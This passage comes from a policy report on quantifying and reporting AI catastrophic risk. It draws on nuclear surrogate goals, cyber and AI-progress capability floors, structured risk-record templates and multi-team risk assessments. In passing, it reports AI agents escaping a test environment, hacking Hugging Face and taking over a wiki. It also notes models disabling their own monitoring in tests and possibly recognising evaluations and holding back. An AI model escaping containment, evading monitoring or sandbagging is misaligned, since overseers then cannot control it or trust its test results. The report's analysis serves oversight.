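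White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, reproduces the calculation that ties these guidelines to the health goals. An American's yearly risk of accidental death is about 5 in 10,000, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. For cancer, the same step gives 2 in a million. A study of the Surry plant in Virginia supplied the link between events and deaths. In a very bad early release, someone living nearby would have about a 3% chance of dying soon afterwards. In the worst later release, the chance of eventually dying of cancer would be about 0.4%. Dividing each goal by the matching chance gives the highest acceptable frequency:

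$$\text{early release: } \frac{5 \times 10^{-7}}{0.03} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-5}, \qquad \text{core damage: } \frac{2 \times 10^{-6}}{0.004} = 5 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The regulator's staff rounded these down to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. They had also assumed that every core damage accident leads to the worst release, although White points out that this release accounted for only about 0.2% of the cancer risk at Surry. The core damage guideline is therefore probably much stricter than the cancer goal requires, at least for Surry. The commission's advisory committee had already proposed 1 in 10,000 as a goal for core melts in 1980, before the Surry study, so the figure did not originate in this calculation, which serves as a check on it.

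Another surrogate, a limit on the frequency of a "large release", also failed. In 1986 the commission proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define the term. The staff spent years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the commission let them stop. A limit on a surrogate can accidentally become a new safety policy if nobody works out what it implies for the original goal.

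### What the nuclear surrogates leave out

Core damage frequency does not account for how many people live near a plant. The health goals limit the risk to an individual, so the population cancels out of the calculation. A plant near a city and a plant in a desert can have the same core damage frequency, although an accident near the city could kill far more people.

Neither the goals nor the surrogates cover contaminated land or economic losses. The commission's staff acknowledged in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how serious contamination could be, but in 2000 they advised against a separate goal for contamination because the tools for estimating it were too weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commission chose to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis and did not change the goals. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that risk assessments covered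 only damage to the reactor core and omitted the used fuel stored in pools.

The conversion from core damage to deaths also depends on the type of reactor. The Surry figures apply to reactors cooled by ordinary water, and some new designs have no core that could melt in the same way. Under Part 53, the new US rule for licensing reactors, applicants propose their own risk measures, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). This suits unusual designs, but two applicants could then report quantities that nobody can compare, as AI developers already do.

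### AI risks without a defensible figure

No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so there is no history from which to estimate the frequency of such events. Models have overstepped their limits in tests, but these incidents do not show how often such behaviour would lead to deaths. A developer could count precursors, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, much as a nuclear operator estimates core damage. But the nuclear staff had a study that gave them the 3% and the 0.4%, and there is no comparable figure for the chance that an AI precursor becomes a catastrophe. A developer could therefore report the count but not convert it into deaths.

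Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their cyberattack formula to biological attacks and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers cannot observe any of the three factors (attempts, success rate and harm per success). Experts can still estimate them, as the biosecurity specialists did in the forecasting study described earlier, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against. Errors in cybercrime estimates, by contrast, will eventually show up in victim surveys or insurance claims.

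Current tests are not good enough to supply the missing estimates. Models already score close to the maximum on some tests of knowledge, and evidence on how much they help with a whole attack is sparse and inconsistent. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process, has been accepted across companies and still has room for higher scores. They describe a threshold that could be used if experts supplied the missing estimates. A model would cross it if, at the 90th percentile of a simulation, the model multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. Read literally, this threshold would be met if one in ten simulated results showed such an increase. The increase would also have to come from the steps that currently hold attackers back, because help with an easy step changes little.

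Anterola and colleagues do not try to model the harm from automated AI research because such research has no single route to harm and no precedent.

### A fixed test that triggers safeguards

Anterola and colleagues estimate losses from cyberattacks, but they also propose a surrogate that does not depend on those estimates. Under it, a developer must strengthen its model's safeguards if the model completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a corporate network even once, within a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. They call this a floor, meaning a minimum that every company would accept and any company could exceed.

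They prefer "any full success" to a cut-off such as 5% because no model before 2026 had achieved one. The first success therefore marks a visible change, while anyone could dispute a 5% cut-off.

The computing budget has to be part of the definition because success rates rise with it. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A developer that tested with 10 million tokens could truthfully report no successes for a model that would succeed with 100 million. A fixed budget also becomes less realistic over time. If the price of tokens falls tenfold, criminals can afford ten times as many, so developers should also report a result at a larger budget.

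The test setup, which includes the exact set of tasks and the software that runs the model and gives it tools, matters just as much. On CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks with its own setup. The best score that Anterola and colleagues cite for the full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%. A reader who saw only the name of the test could easily assume the two scores are comparable.

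The number of attempts also has to be the same for everyone. Anterola and colleagues' rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the exact method they use, a single success always meets this condition. More attempts therefore make a trigger more likely. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of triggering the floor in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100, so a developer that could choose the number would have a reason to choose 10.

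GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview passed this floor in April 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, did not. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models, which have very probably passed it too. If so, readers can use the floor to tell that all the leading models need strong safeguards, but not which is the most dangerous.

Anterola and colleagues therefore want more floors above this one, including one for finding unknown software flaws without human help and one for breaking into well-defended targets. Models have arguably passed the first for open-source software, where one automated system found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

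### A break in the rate of progress

For automated AI research, the proposed surrogate is the speed at which a company's models improve. A company crosses the floor if its progress is at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that also determines which models take part in AIRO. If $C$ is a model's score and $t$ its release date, the rate of progress between an earlier model 1 and a later model 2 is

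$$r = \frac{C_2 - C_1}{t_2 - t_1}.$$

The company crosses the floor if the two models are at least three months apart and $r / r_0 \ge 5$, where $r_0$ is the trend in a fixed earlier period. The period has to stay fixed because a trend that included recent models would rise with them and could hide a steady acceleration.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which describes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Anthropic's threshold in April 2026 was a doubling of the rate over a year. The two give the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three:

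$$(5 - 1) \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 1 \text{ year}, \qquad (2 - 1) \times 1 = 1 \text{ year}.$$

Mythos Preview did not cross this floor. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the trend of 16.4 points a year between two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. This result is for April 2026, and progress since then could have been faster or slower.

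The floor misses acceleration that is slower but lasts longer. At 2.66 times the trend, a company would gain an extra year of progress, as much as the floor requires, in about seven months without crossing the floor. A company could also run at four times the trend for two years, gain six extra years of progress and stay below the floor. A rule based on the total extra progress over a year would catch both cases.

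The measure also covers progress made before the resulting model could help with research. Progress may speed up for other reasons, such as a larger computing budget. Anterola and colleagues reply that rapid progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because defenders have less time to prepare. A company could also stay below the floor by delaying a release, so the measure should use the date when the company's own staff could first use the model.

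### Using risk limits to choose capability thresholds

Both floors are capability thresholds, and so far neither is based on a stated limit for harm. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues recommended using such a limit mainly to help set capability thresholds, which would then guide decisions about what to train or release. They cite US nuclear regulation as a precedent.

Suppose a company accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model leads to an attack killing at least 50 people, and expects 20 groups to attempt one. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. The company would ask experts what test score corresponds to that chance and set its capability threshold there, or lower to allow for error.

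Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A company that has fixed its limit in advance will find it harder to rationalize accepting more risk when a release is due. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently across different dangers, and adopt better safeguards as they appear without changing the goal. The paper does not rely on the limit directly, mainly because AI risk estimates are so unreliable, but Koessler and colleagues wanted risk limits to be used more directly as estimates improved.

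Work from 2026 gives little reason to change the recommendation. Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus in the field, and Anterola and colleagues use their cyber floor to inform thresholds rather than to decide releases, explicitly following Koessler and colleagues. But they justify the floor by the jump from no successes to some, rather than deriving it from a risk limit, and say it would stand even if their loss estimates changed. This makes the floor easier to defend while loss estimates are so uncertain, but it means nobody can say how much risk a model just below the floor would carry.

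### What makes a surrogate valid

A useful surrogate needs a tested link to harm, room for scores to rise, results that independent groups can repeat, and some protection against models that detect tests. The two proposed AI surrogates only partly meet these requirements.

| Requirement | Simulated network attack | Rate of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tested link to harm | Covers a whole attack, but success against real companies is unknown | Could worsen many risks, by unknown amounts |
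| Room above current scores | Limited, with 6 successes in 10 by April 2026 | Good, if the index keeps adding harder tests |
| Independent repetition | Britain's AI Security Institute tested several models, but no independent group had repeated its work by July 2026 | Possible with public scores, but Anthropic's version uses a different selection of tests |
| Resistance to test recognition | Not shown | Not shown |

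The link to harm is the hardest to establish. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a less capable model can still have dangerous tendencies. It proposes using tests of harmful behaviour alongside tests of capability. For example, two models might both complete the simulated attack, but one might refuse 99% of criminals' requests and the other 50%. A developer that published only the capability result would hide this difference.

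A benchmark fails as a surrogate when models reach the top of its scale, as they nearly have on Cybench. If three successive models scored 93%, 96% and 97% while their success rate in real attacks doubled each time, a reader would wrongly conclude that the danger had levelled off. A reporting standard could prevent this by naming a harder replacement before scores pass, say, 80%, and requiring developers to run both tests on at least one model so that readers can connect the old results to the new.

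Saturation does less damage to a pass-or-fail floor, because a model that passes still needs safeguards however many others pass too.

Any surrogate can be too low if a model recognises the test and holds back. Anterola and colleagues discuss one company's biology trials, in which a newer model seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The newer model might have been less capable, the difference might have been chance, or the model might have recognised the trial and held back. A fixed public test makes this problem worse, since its description can end up in a model's training data. AI Luminate, a safety benchmark that Vanschoren describes, mixes public and private questions to make cheating harder. A capability floor could use a public test and a private one of similar difficulty, and a large gap between the two scores would be a reason to distrust both.

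### From numbers to scenarios to capabilities

The nuclear regulator faced a similar problem with uneven evidence. In 1990 it told its staff to consider the safety goals routinely, but allowed anything from a numerical comparison to an engineering judgement, depending on how much was known. A reporting standard for AI could be more definite by specifying what to report at each level of evidence.

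| Evidence available | What to report | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Records or trials that can check at least some of the main inputs | A probability or expected harm, with a range | Common cybercrime |
| A credible scenario, but no basis for estimating how often anyone will attempt it | The chance of success if someone tries, and the harm if they succeed | Sabotage of a power grid |
| No basis for estimating harm, but a usable surrogate | The result on a fixed test or measure | Automated AI research |
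| No usable surrogate | The missing evidence, and the safeguards in place until someone supplies it | Biological attacks |

The standard should assign each risk to a row. Otherwise, a developer with an embarrassing number would have a reason to claim that the evidence was too weak to support publishing it. Developers with better evidence could still report more than the row requires. In the lower rows, developers could also add experts' guesses, if labeled as such.

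Developers that report a probability should also publish the scenario and capability results behind it. If company A can estimate the yearly risk of an attack and company B can only report a test result, readers can then compare the two on that test. They should not treat B's missing probability as zero, or assume B's model is safer because its report contains no alarming figure.

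## Building the reporting template

A developer that has chosen a unit, period, baseline, scenario and method still has to record these choices where readers can find them. System cards are usually long documents, often PDFs. A researcher comparing thirty of them has to find the relevant sentences in each one and interpret them, and another researcher may interpret them differently.

A structured report divides information into named fields, each with a definition and a set of permitted answers. It is machine-readable if software can extract each answer without interpreting prose. For example, one field might contain the number 50 and the next the word "deaths". The developer can still publish a PDF alongside the report for reasoning that doesn't fit into fields.

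Compulsory fields make it obvious when a developer leaves out the baseline. Fixed units prevent one company from reporting a percentage while another reports a fraction. Software can reject errors such as a probability of 1.3 or a period that ends before it begins. If every change creates a new version and the old versions stay available, readers can see when a figure changed and by how much.

### Existing templates

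The closest thing to a common risk report is the Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission requires signatories to give the report to its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, by the time they put a model on the market. The report has to contain:

- the versions of the model in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ
- the reasons why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
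- the risk estimates, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model at its full abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. A company has to send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules would give a structured report most of its version history. But the Code lists a report's contents without prescribing a layout, so the estimate could be a single sentence deep in a long document, in any permitted format. A company may cover several models in one report if their assessments depend on each other.

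In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers' biological evaluations were hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differed. One of its main recommendations is a standard format for reporting biological uplift. The Code already has a form with fixed fields for general technical information. Dastra's copy, *Model Documentation Form*, includes fields for the model's unique identifier and a list of its public versions. A risk report could reuse both fields.

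On 4 November 2025, the Commission also published a template for reporting serious incidents that involve the most advanced general-purpose models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the nine items that developers have to report, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and any related near misses. The template covers harm that has already happened, so none of the items is a probability.

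A developer has to send an initial report, regular updates and a final report, so act legal expects the template to have a field for the report's status. The Commission's draft form for a different group of products, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one. It also fixes the format of dates and provides tick boxes for the type of harm, but the company describes the effects in free text. The company also states whether it has reviewed its risk assessment since the incident and still considers it adequate. A risk report could similarly link incidents to the risk assessment by listing those that occurred since its last version.

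A reporting form leaves open which incidents a company should report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required one. It filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. How many reports a company files therefore depends partly on how willing it is to report, which limits the value of these counts for estimating incident rates.

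According to Fischer and Presta, California law requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met it.

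The OECD's reporting framework accompanies a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process. Companies volunteer answers, mostly in prose, to questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Because each submission describes a company rather than a model, it has no natural place for the probability of a particular harm.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks, and produced a three-page template. Developers fill in details such as the number of test questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. They also state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and describe any notable disagreement about the results. Outsiders can use the same criteria to score a report.

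STREAM covers how tests are reported, not their quality, and has no fixed field for the probability of harm, but it would work well for reporting the evidence behind a risk estimate. McCaslin and colleagues point out that when OpenAI tested o3, it changed a published benchmark on laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A reader who knew only the benchmark's name might compare o3's score with another model's score on the easier multiple-choice version.

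The most fully machine-readable proposal is the "AI risk manifest" in *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The manifest is a file that would accompany an AI system and describe its intended use, training data, bias, energy use and legal status in different countries. Its examples are mainly in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values. The manifest has no field for the probability or severity of a catastrophe. One example rates a privacy risk as "medium" without defining the word, so software could read the rating but not compare it with another company's "medium".

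| Template | Who fills it in | Who sees it | Probability or severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Developers that have signed the Code | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | Both, in a format the developer chooses |
| EU serious-incident template | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Harm that has occurred |
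| EU draft form for high-risk systems | The system's provider or another responsible party | National authorities | Type of harm and number of users affected |
| OECD Hiroshima framework | Companies that volunteer | The public | Neither |
| STREAM | Developers and evaluators | Readers of the model's report | A conclusion about capability or risk, in any form |
| AI risk manifest (proposal) | Developers, with auditors checking | Regulators, buyers and users | Neither |

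### A worked record

None of these templates has a separate field for each choice that affects a risk estimate, but the invented record below does. It uses the earlier example of a developer that puts the yearly chance of an attack killing at least 50 people at about 1 in 40,000.

```json
{
  "record_id": "examplelab-0042",
  "record_version": 2,
  "status": "estimated",
  "model_version": "example-3.0.1",
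  "release_condition": "public_access",
  "safeguards": "in_force_at_release",
  "scenario_id": "hospital-attack-v2",
  "harm_unit": "deaths",
  "severity_level": 50,
  "period": {"start": "2027-01-01", "end": "2027-12-31"},
  "baseline": "all_current_models_except_this_one",
  "estimate": {
    "quantity": "exceedance_probability",
    "statistic": "mean",
    "value": 0.000025
  },
  "range": {"low": 0.000001, "high": 0.0001, "coverage": 0.90},
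  "confidence": {
    "level": "low",
    "evidence": "limited",
    "agreement": "medium"
  },
  "method_version": "common-method-1.2",
  "evidence": [
    {"document": "safeguard-test-17", "fingerprint": "9f2c41d8"}
  ],
  "assessor": {
    "name": "Example Audit Ltd",
    "role": "external",
    "paid_by": "developer"
  }
}
```

The fingerprint is a code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change the code, so readers can check that the developer has not replaced the document. A real fingerprint would be longer.

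| Field | What it records here | What an empty field would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Record version | This is the second version of the estimate | Whether the figure has changed |
| Model version | The exact model assessed | Whether the developer has retrained the model since |
| Release condition and safeguards | Anyone can use the model, with its normal safeguards | Whether a low figure reflects a weak model or restricted access |
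| Scenario | The second wording of a shared hospital scenario | Whether two developers had the same attack in mind |
| Harm unit and severity level | At least 50 deaths | Whether an incident means 50 deaths or 50,000 |
| Period | The calendar year 2027 | Whether the figure covers a month or a decade |
| Baseline | The same world without this model | Whether a zero means that the model is harmless or that its competitors are just as dangerous |
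| Estimate | The mean exceedance probability | Whether the figure is a mean or a most likely value, which can be many times lower |
| Range | The developer is 90% sure that the true value lies inside it | Whether the estimate could be wrong by 10% or by a factor of 100 |
| Confidence | Limited evidence, medium agreement | Whether the estimate followed two years of trials or an afternoon's discussion |
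| Method version | The edition of the common method, including its table for converting test scores | Whether a new figure reflects a change in the model or in the method |
| Evidence | The test behind the estimate | Whether anyone could check it |
| Assessor | An outside firm that the developer pays | Whether the team that wants to release the model assessed its own work |

The assessor field could use the EU Code's categories, which separate the people who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who provide assurance. A company can meet the Code's rule on responsibilities by putting risk assessment under an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for assigning these roles.

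A record describes one model, under one release condition, at one severity level. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos would therefore need separate records. GovAI found that biological evaluations have concentrated on standard public releases and covered programmes for trusted users less consistently, and separate records would help address this weakness. To draw an F-N curve, a developer would submit records for several severity levels.

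The status field distinguishes a zero from a missing figure. Suppose three developers report probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, and a fourth leaves the probability blank. Software that treats the blank as zero gives an average of 0.15% instead of 0.2%, and the developer that reported nothing looks safest. A developer that leaves the probability blank should therefore have to choose a reason, such as "not estimated" or "withheld". The EU Code similarly requires companies to record what they do not yet know about an incident. A developer that could not estimate a probability would enter "not estimated" and report a test result in a separate field.

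### What software can check

Software can check some rules within a single record, such as whether the probability lies between 0 and 1. It can check others by comparing records. For the same model, scenario, period and conditions,

$$P(\text{at least 1,000 deaths}) \le P(\text{at least 50 deaths}).$$

If a developer's records break this rule, at least one of them is wrong. Other oddities should produce a warning instead of a rejection. For example, a mean above the top of its own range may be a typing error, but it can also be correct when the range is extremely wide.

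These checks miss errors that look plausible. An employee who is used to percentages might enter 0.0025 for a probability of 0.0025%. The correct entry is 0.000025, so the record would overstate the risk by a factor of 100 and still pass. Small error rates also add up across fields. If each of 20 fields has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the share of records with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

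Whoever runs the system could compare a random sample of records with the underlying documents and publish the error rate.

A correct entry can still come from a misleading test. Wasi and colleagues distinguish integrity, which means that nobody has altered a value since the developer signed it, from truthfulness, which means that the developer obtained it fairly. A digital signature can establish only integrity. To check truthfulness, they want independent auditors to rerun tests on the same data. Auditors can do this for a benchmark score, but they cannot repeat the year 2027 to measure how often an attack occurs. For a risk estimate, they can check the inputs, repeat the calculation and question the assumptions.

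### Custom tags in financial reporting

Many financial regulators collect machine-readable reports in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring from the largest listed companies in 2009. A company labels each figure in its accounts with a tag from a shared dictionary, along with the unit and the period. Analysts can then use software to collect thousands of companies' revenues without reading the reports themselves.

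Common mistakes include wrong signs and wrong scales. If a table is in thousands of dollars and someone tags the entry "5,000" as $5,000, the company appears to have earned a thousandth of its real revenue. Software can catch some of these errors by adding up the parts of an account and comparing them with the total. Fewer such checks work for risk records because probabilities usually can't be added this way.

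Companies can also create their own tags when the dictionary has none that fits. This is necessary because no dictionary can anticipate every kind of business, but automatic comparisons leave out figures with custom tags, which gives a company with an embarrassing figure a reason to create one. For example, if most AI developers reported "deaths" and one created the tag "immediate_deaths", which excludes people who die of their injuries months later, a search for "deaths" would miss that developer.

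EU rules for listed companies' annual reports limit this problem by requiring companies to link most custom tags to the closest broader tag in the common dictionary. If AI developers had to do the same, a reader would at least know that "immediate_deaths" was part of "deaths" and that total deaths could be higher. A stricter rule would require every developer to fill in the standard fields and allow custom fields only as additions.

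The shared dictionary needs updating too. Wasi and colleagues suggest leaving years between major versions of their format, with smaller extensions in between, because frequent changes would exhaust the companies that have to comply. AI scenarios and methods will probably need to change more often. The worked record therefore gives each scenario and method its own version number, so a standards body could revise the hospital scenario without changing the other fields.

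Some object that reporting standards favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff. Wasi and colleagues reply that small companies suffer more from having to satisfy incompatible sets of rules. Filling in the worked record would take little time, but producing the estimate could be expensive. A small developer would benefit most from a common method and a ready-made table for converting test scores.

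### Bills of materials and government buyers

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When researchers find a security flaw in a component, organisations can search these lists to see which of their products use that component. Risk records could be used in a similar way. If a hospital's software supplier listed the AI model inside its product, and the developer later raised the model's risk estimate, the hospital could find out which of its systems were affected.

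Wasi and colleagues describe how these lists spread in the United States without a treaty, through Executive Order 14028 in 2021 and later purchasing requirements. They hope AI manifests will spread the same way. A company that needs a record to sell to one large buyer can reuse it for others at almost no cost, so buyers in one country can influence suppliers elsewhere.

Purchasing rules would do less to make catastrophic risk estimates accurate. A hospital can easily refuse to buy from a supplier that provides no record, but it has neither the expertise nor much incentive to check a 1-in-40,000 chance of an attack that would mostly harm other people. Purchasing rules also don't affect a developer that gives its model away. Buyers could therefore help make the format common, but a regulator or independent auditor would have to check the contents.

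### Boilerplate and undefined numbers

Companies can fill in every field and still tell readers very little. If a template has a field for the main reason an estimate could be wrong, a developer might write that "the science of AI risk assessment is still developing". That would be true of every model, and the developer could repeat it for years. The template could instead require one specific assumption and the figure that would result if it were false, as in the earlier entry about the 40 safeguard testers. Software could also flag answers copied from a company's previous report.

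Numbers can be just as uninformative if their fields are badly defined. For example, the short sample file in the manifest paper gives a model's energy use as 0.05 kilowatt-hours "per 1k", without specifying a thousand of what. The longer sample file gives 2.1 watt-hours per thousand tokens for a different invented system. If the first figure also refers to tokens, it equals 50 watt-hours, about 24 times as much. If it refers to requests, readers can't compare the two without knowing how long the requests are. A field called "incidents" would cause the same problem in a risk report unless the template defined what counts as one.

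### Public and confidential versions

Some of the evidence behind a risk estimate could help attackers. A full report might describe how testers got round a model's safeguards, or which steps towards a biological weapon the model made easier. Under the EU Code, companies give the AI Office the complete Model Report, except for anything national security law requires them to remove. They also publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, leaving out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

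The summary need only include a high-level description of the results. A developer could give the AI Office a probability of 1 in 1,000 and tell the public only that the risk is "low". It would be better for a risk record to give the same figures in both versions and withhold only the sensitive evidence.

| Part of the record | Public version | Regulator's version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, range and confidence | In full | The same figures |
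| Scenario | Identifier and general description | Target, method and resources in detail |
| Tests | Scores and number of attempts | Tasks, transcripts and ways round the safeguards |
| Amount of use | Rounded number of users | Exact numbers of users and queries |
| Assessor | Organisation and who paid it | Names and qualifications of staff |

The headline figure would seldom help an attacker, because knowing that the risk is 1 in 40,000 does not make an attack easier. But if one company's records showed that its safeguards failed far more often than its competitors', criminals would know which model to try first. A regulator could let the company delay publishing the figure until it had fixed the problem, as long as the public record showed that a figure was missing and when it would appear.

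Readers also need some assurance about the evidence they can't see. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the public report. The public record could also contain a cryptographic hash of the confidential file, so that the regulator could prove which version it had received if a dispute arose. The hash should cover the whole file plus a long random string. If it covered only a rating with five possible values, anyone could hash all five and see which one matched.

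The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If developers submitted machine-readable records, a regulator could combine their confidential figures into an industry total and publish it without naming the companies. The total would need to include at least three developers, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

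## Comparing completed reports

Readers will sometimes have two finished reports whose fields contain different units, periods and baselines. Two invented developers illustrate the problem:

- Developer A reports a 0.5% chance, over five years, of an incident with 50 or more deaths, as an absolute risk.
- Developer B reports that its model adds $200 million a year to cyber losses compared with a world that has only the existing models. Its range is $20 million to $2 billion.

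### What a reader can convert

The period is easy to convert. If the risk is constant, A's 0.5% over five years is about 0.1% a year, and both figures then cover one year.

The unit is harder to convert. A's incidents kill at least 50 people each, so a 0.1% yearly chance means at least 0.05 expected deaths a year. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, that comes to at least $710,000 a year. B's figure is about 280 times larger, but this doesn't show that B's model is far more dangerous, because A's figure is only a minimum. If A's incidents killed 14,000 people on average, the two figures would be equal. If A's estimate refers to an epidemic that kills a million people, its figure is $14.2 billion a year.

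Readers can't convert B's figure into a chance of 50 deaths without more information, because $200 million a year could come from thousands of small frauds or from a 2% chance of one $10 billion attack that cuts the power to hospitals.

The baselines don't match either. A's 0.1% may include incidents that would happen without its model. If the chance would still be 0.09% after A withdrew the model, the model adds only 0.01 percentage points. A reader could turn B's figure into a rough absolute one by adding the $500 billion estimate for worldwide cybercrime, but the result, $500.2 billion, would be almost the same for any developer.

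Even B's central figure is ambiguous. It is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top, which suggests it is a median rather than a mean. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the mean would be about $530 million if the range is a 90% interval, or about $400 million if it is a 95% interval.

### An order for checking

A reader can save time by checking the facts that arithmetic cannot repair before doing any detailed calculation.

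| Check | Developer A | Developer B | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same event? | Any incident with 50 or more deaths | Cyber losses of any size | Ask both for an estimate of one shared scenario |
| 2. Same period? | Five years | One year | Convert, if the risk is steady |
| 3. Same baseline? | None | Existing models | Ask A for the risk without its model, and B which models it counted |
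| 4. Same release condition? | Missing | Missing | Ask both |
| 5. Same method version? | Missing | Missing | Ask both to use the common method |
| 6. Same type of central figure? | Missing | Probably a median | Convert, if the developer gives a range and the shape of the distribution |
| 7. Do the ranges overlap? | No range | $20 million to $2 billion | Compare only after the other six checks |

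A and B fail the first check, so a careful reader would stop comparing their estimates and ask both to estimate the same event. Suppose they then use the same baseline, release condition and method to estimate the yearly chance that their models cause an additional hospital attack that kills 50 people. A's median is 1 in 10,000 and B's is 3 in 10,000, and each gives a 90% range that extends a factor of ten above and below the median.

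The ranges overlap widely, but this doesn't make the models equally dangerous. If both distributions are lognormal and the errors are unrelated, the probability that B's true risk is higher is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln (m_B/m_A)}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $m$ is a median, $\sigma$ is the spread on a logarithmic scale and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The answer here is 71%. To be 95% sure, a reader would need B's median to be 26 times A's.

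The comparison is more reliable when both developers use the same method, because they then share many of the same errors. If the uncertainty specific to each developer is only a factor of two either way, the same threefold gap implies a 97% chance that B's model is riskier. Developers should therefore say which part of their uncertainty they share with others.

All of this takes the developers' ranges at face value. Exercises in which several teams assess the same plant give a reason not to.

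### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

From 1998 to 2001, the EU-funded ASSURANCE project had seven teams analyse the same ammonia storage plant. The teams included Britain's HSE, the Dutch institute TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. According to *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), the teams received the same documents and had one chance to visit the site, but each listed the hazards and calculated the risks in its own way. All seven also assessed a common list of eleven accidents, and six gave numerical frequencies.

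The estimated frequencies differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For a rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the lowest estimate was 1 in 6.7 million a year and the highest was 1 in 270 a year.

Part of the gap came from loosely worded scenarios. For one pipe, one team counted 10 metres and others counted up to 900. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in continuous use. The teams also considered different causes of failure and used different databases, or took different numbers from the same database.

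The coordinators then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
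| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Using common inputs reduced disagreement most for pipes. Lauridsen and colleagues put most of the remaining differences at one to two orders of magnitude and name the truck arm as an exception. One team had split the truck arm accident into four causes but had data for only one, so its estimate depended mostly on guesses about the other three. Disagreement about the truck's tank grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

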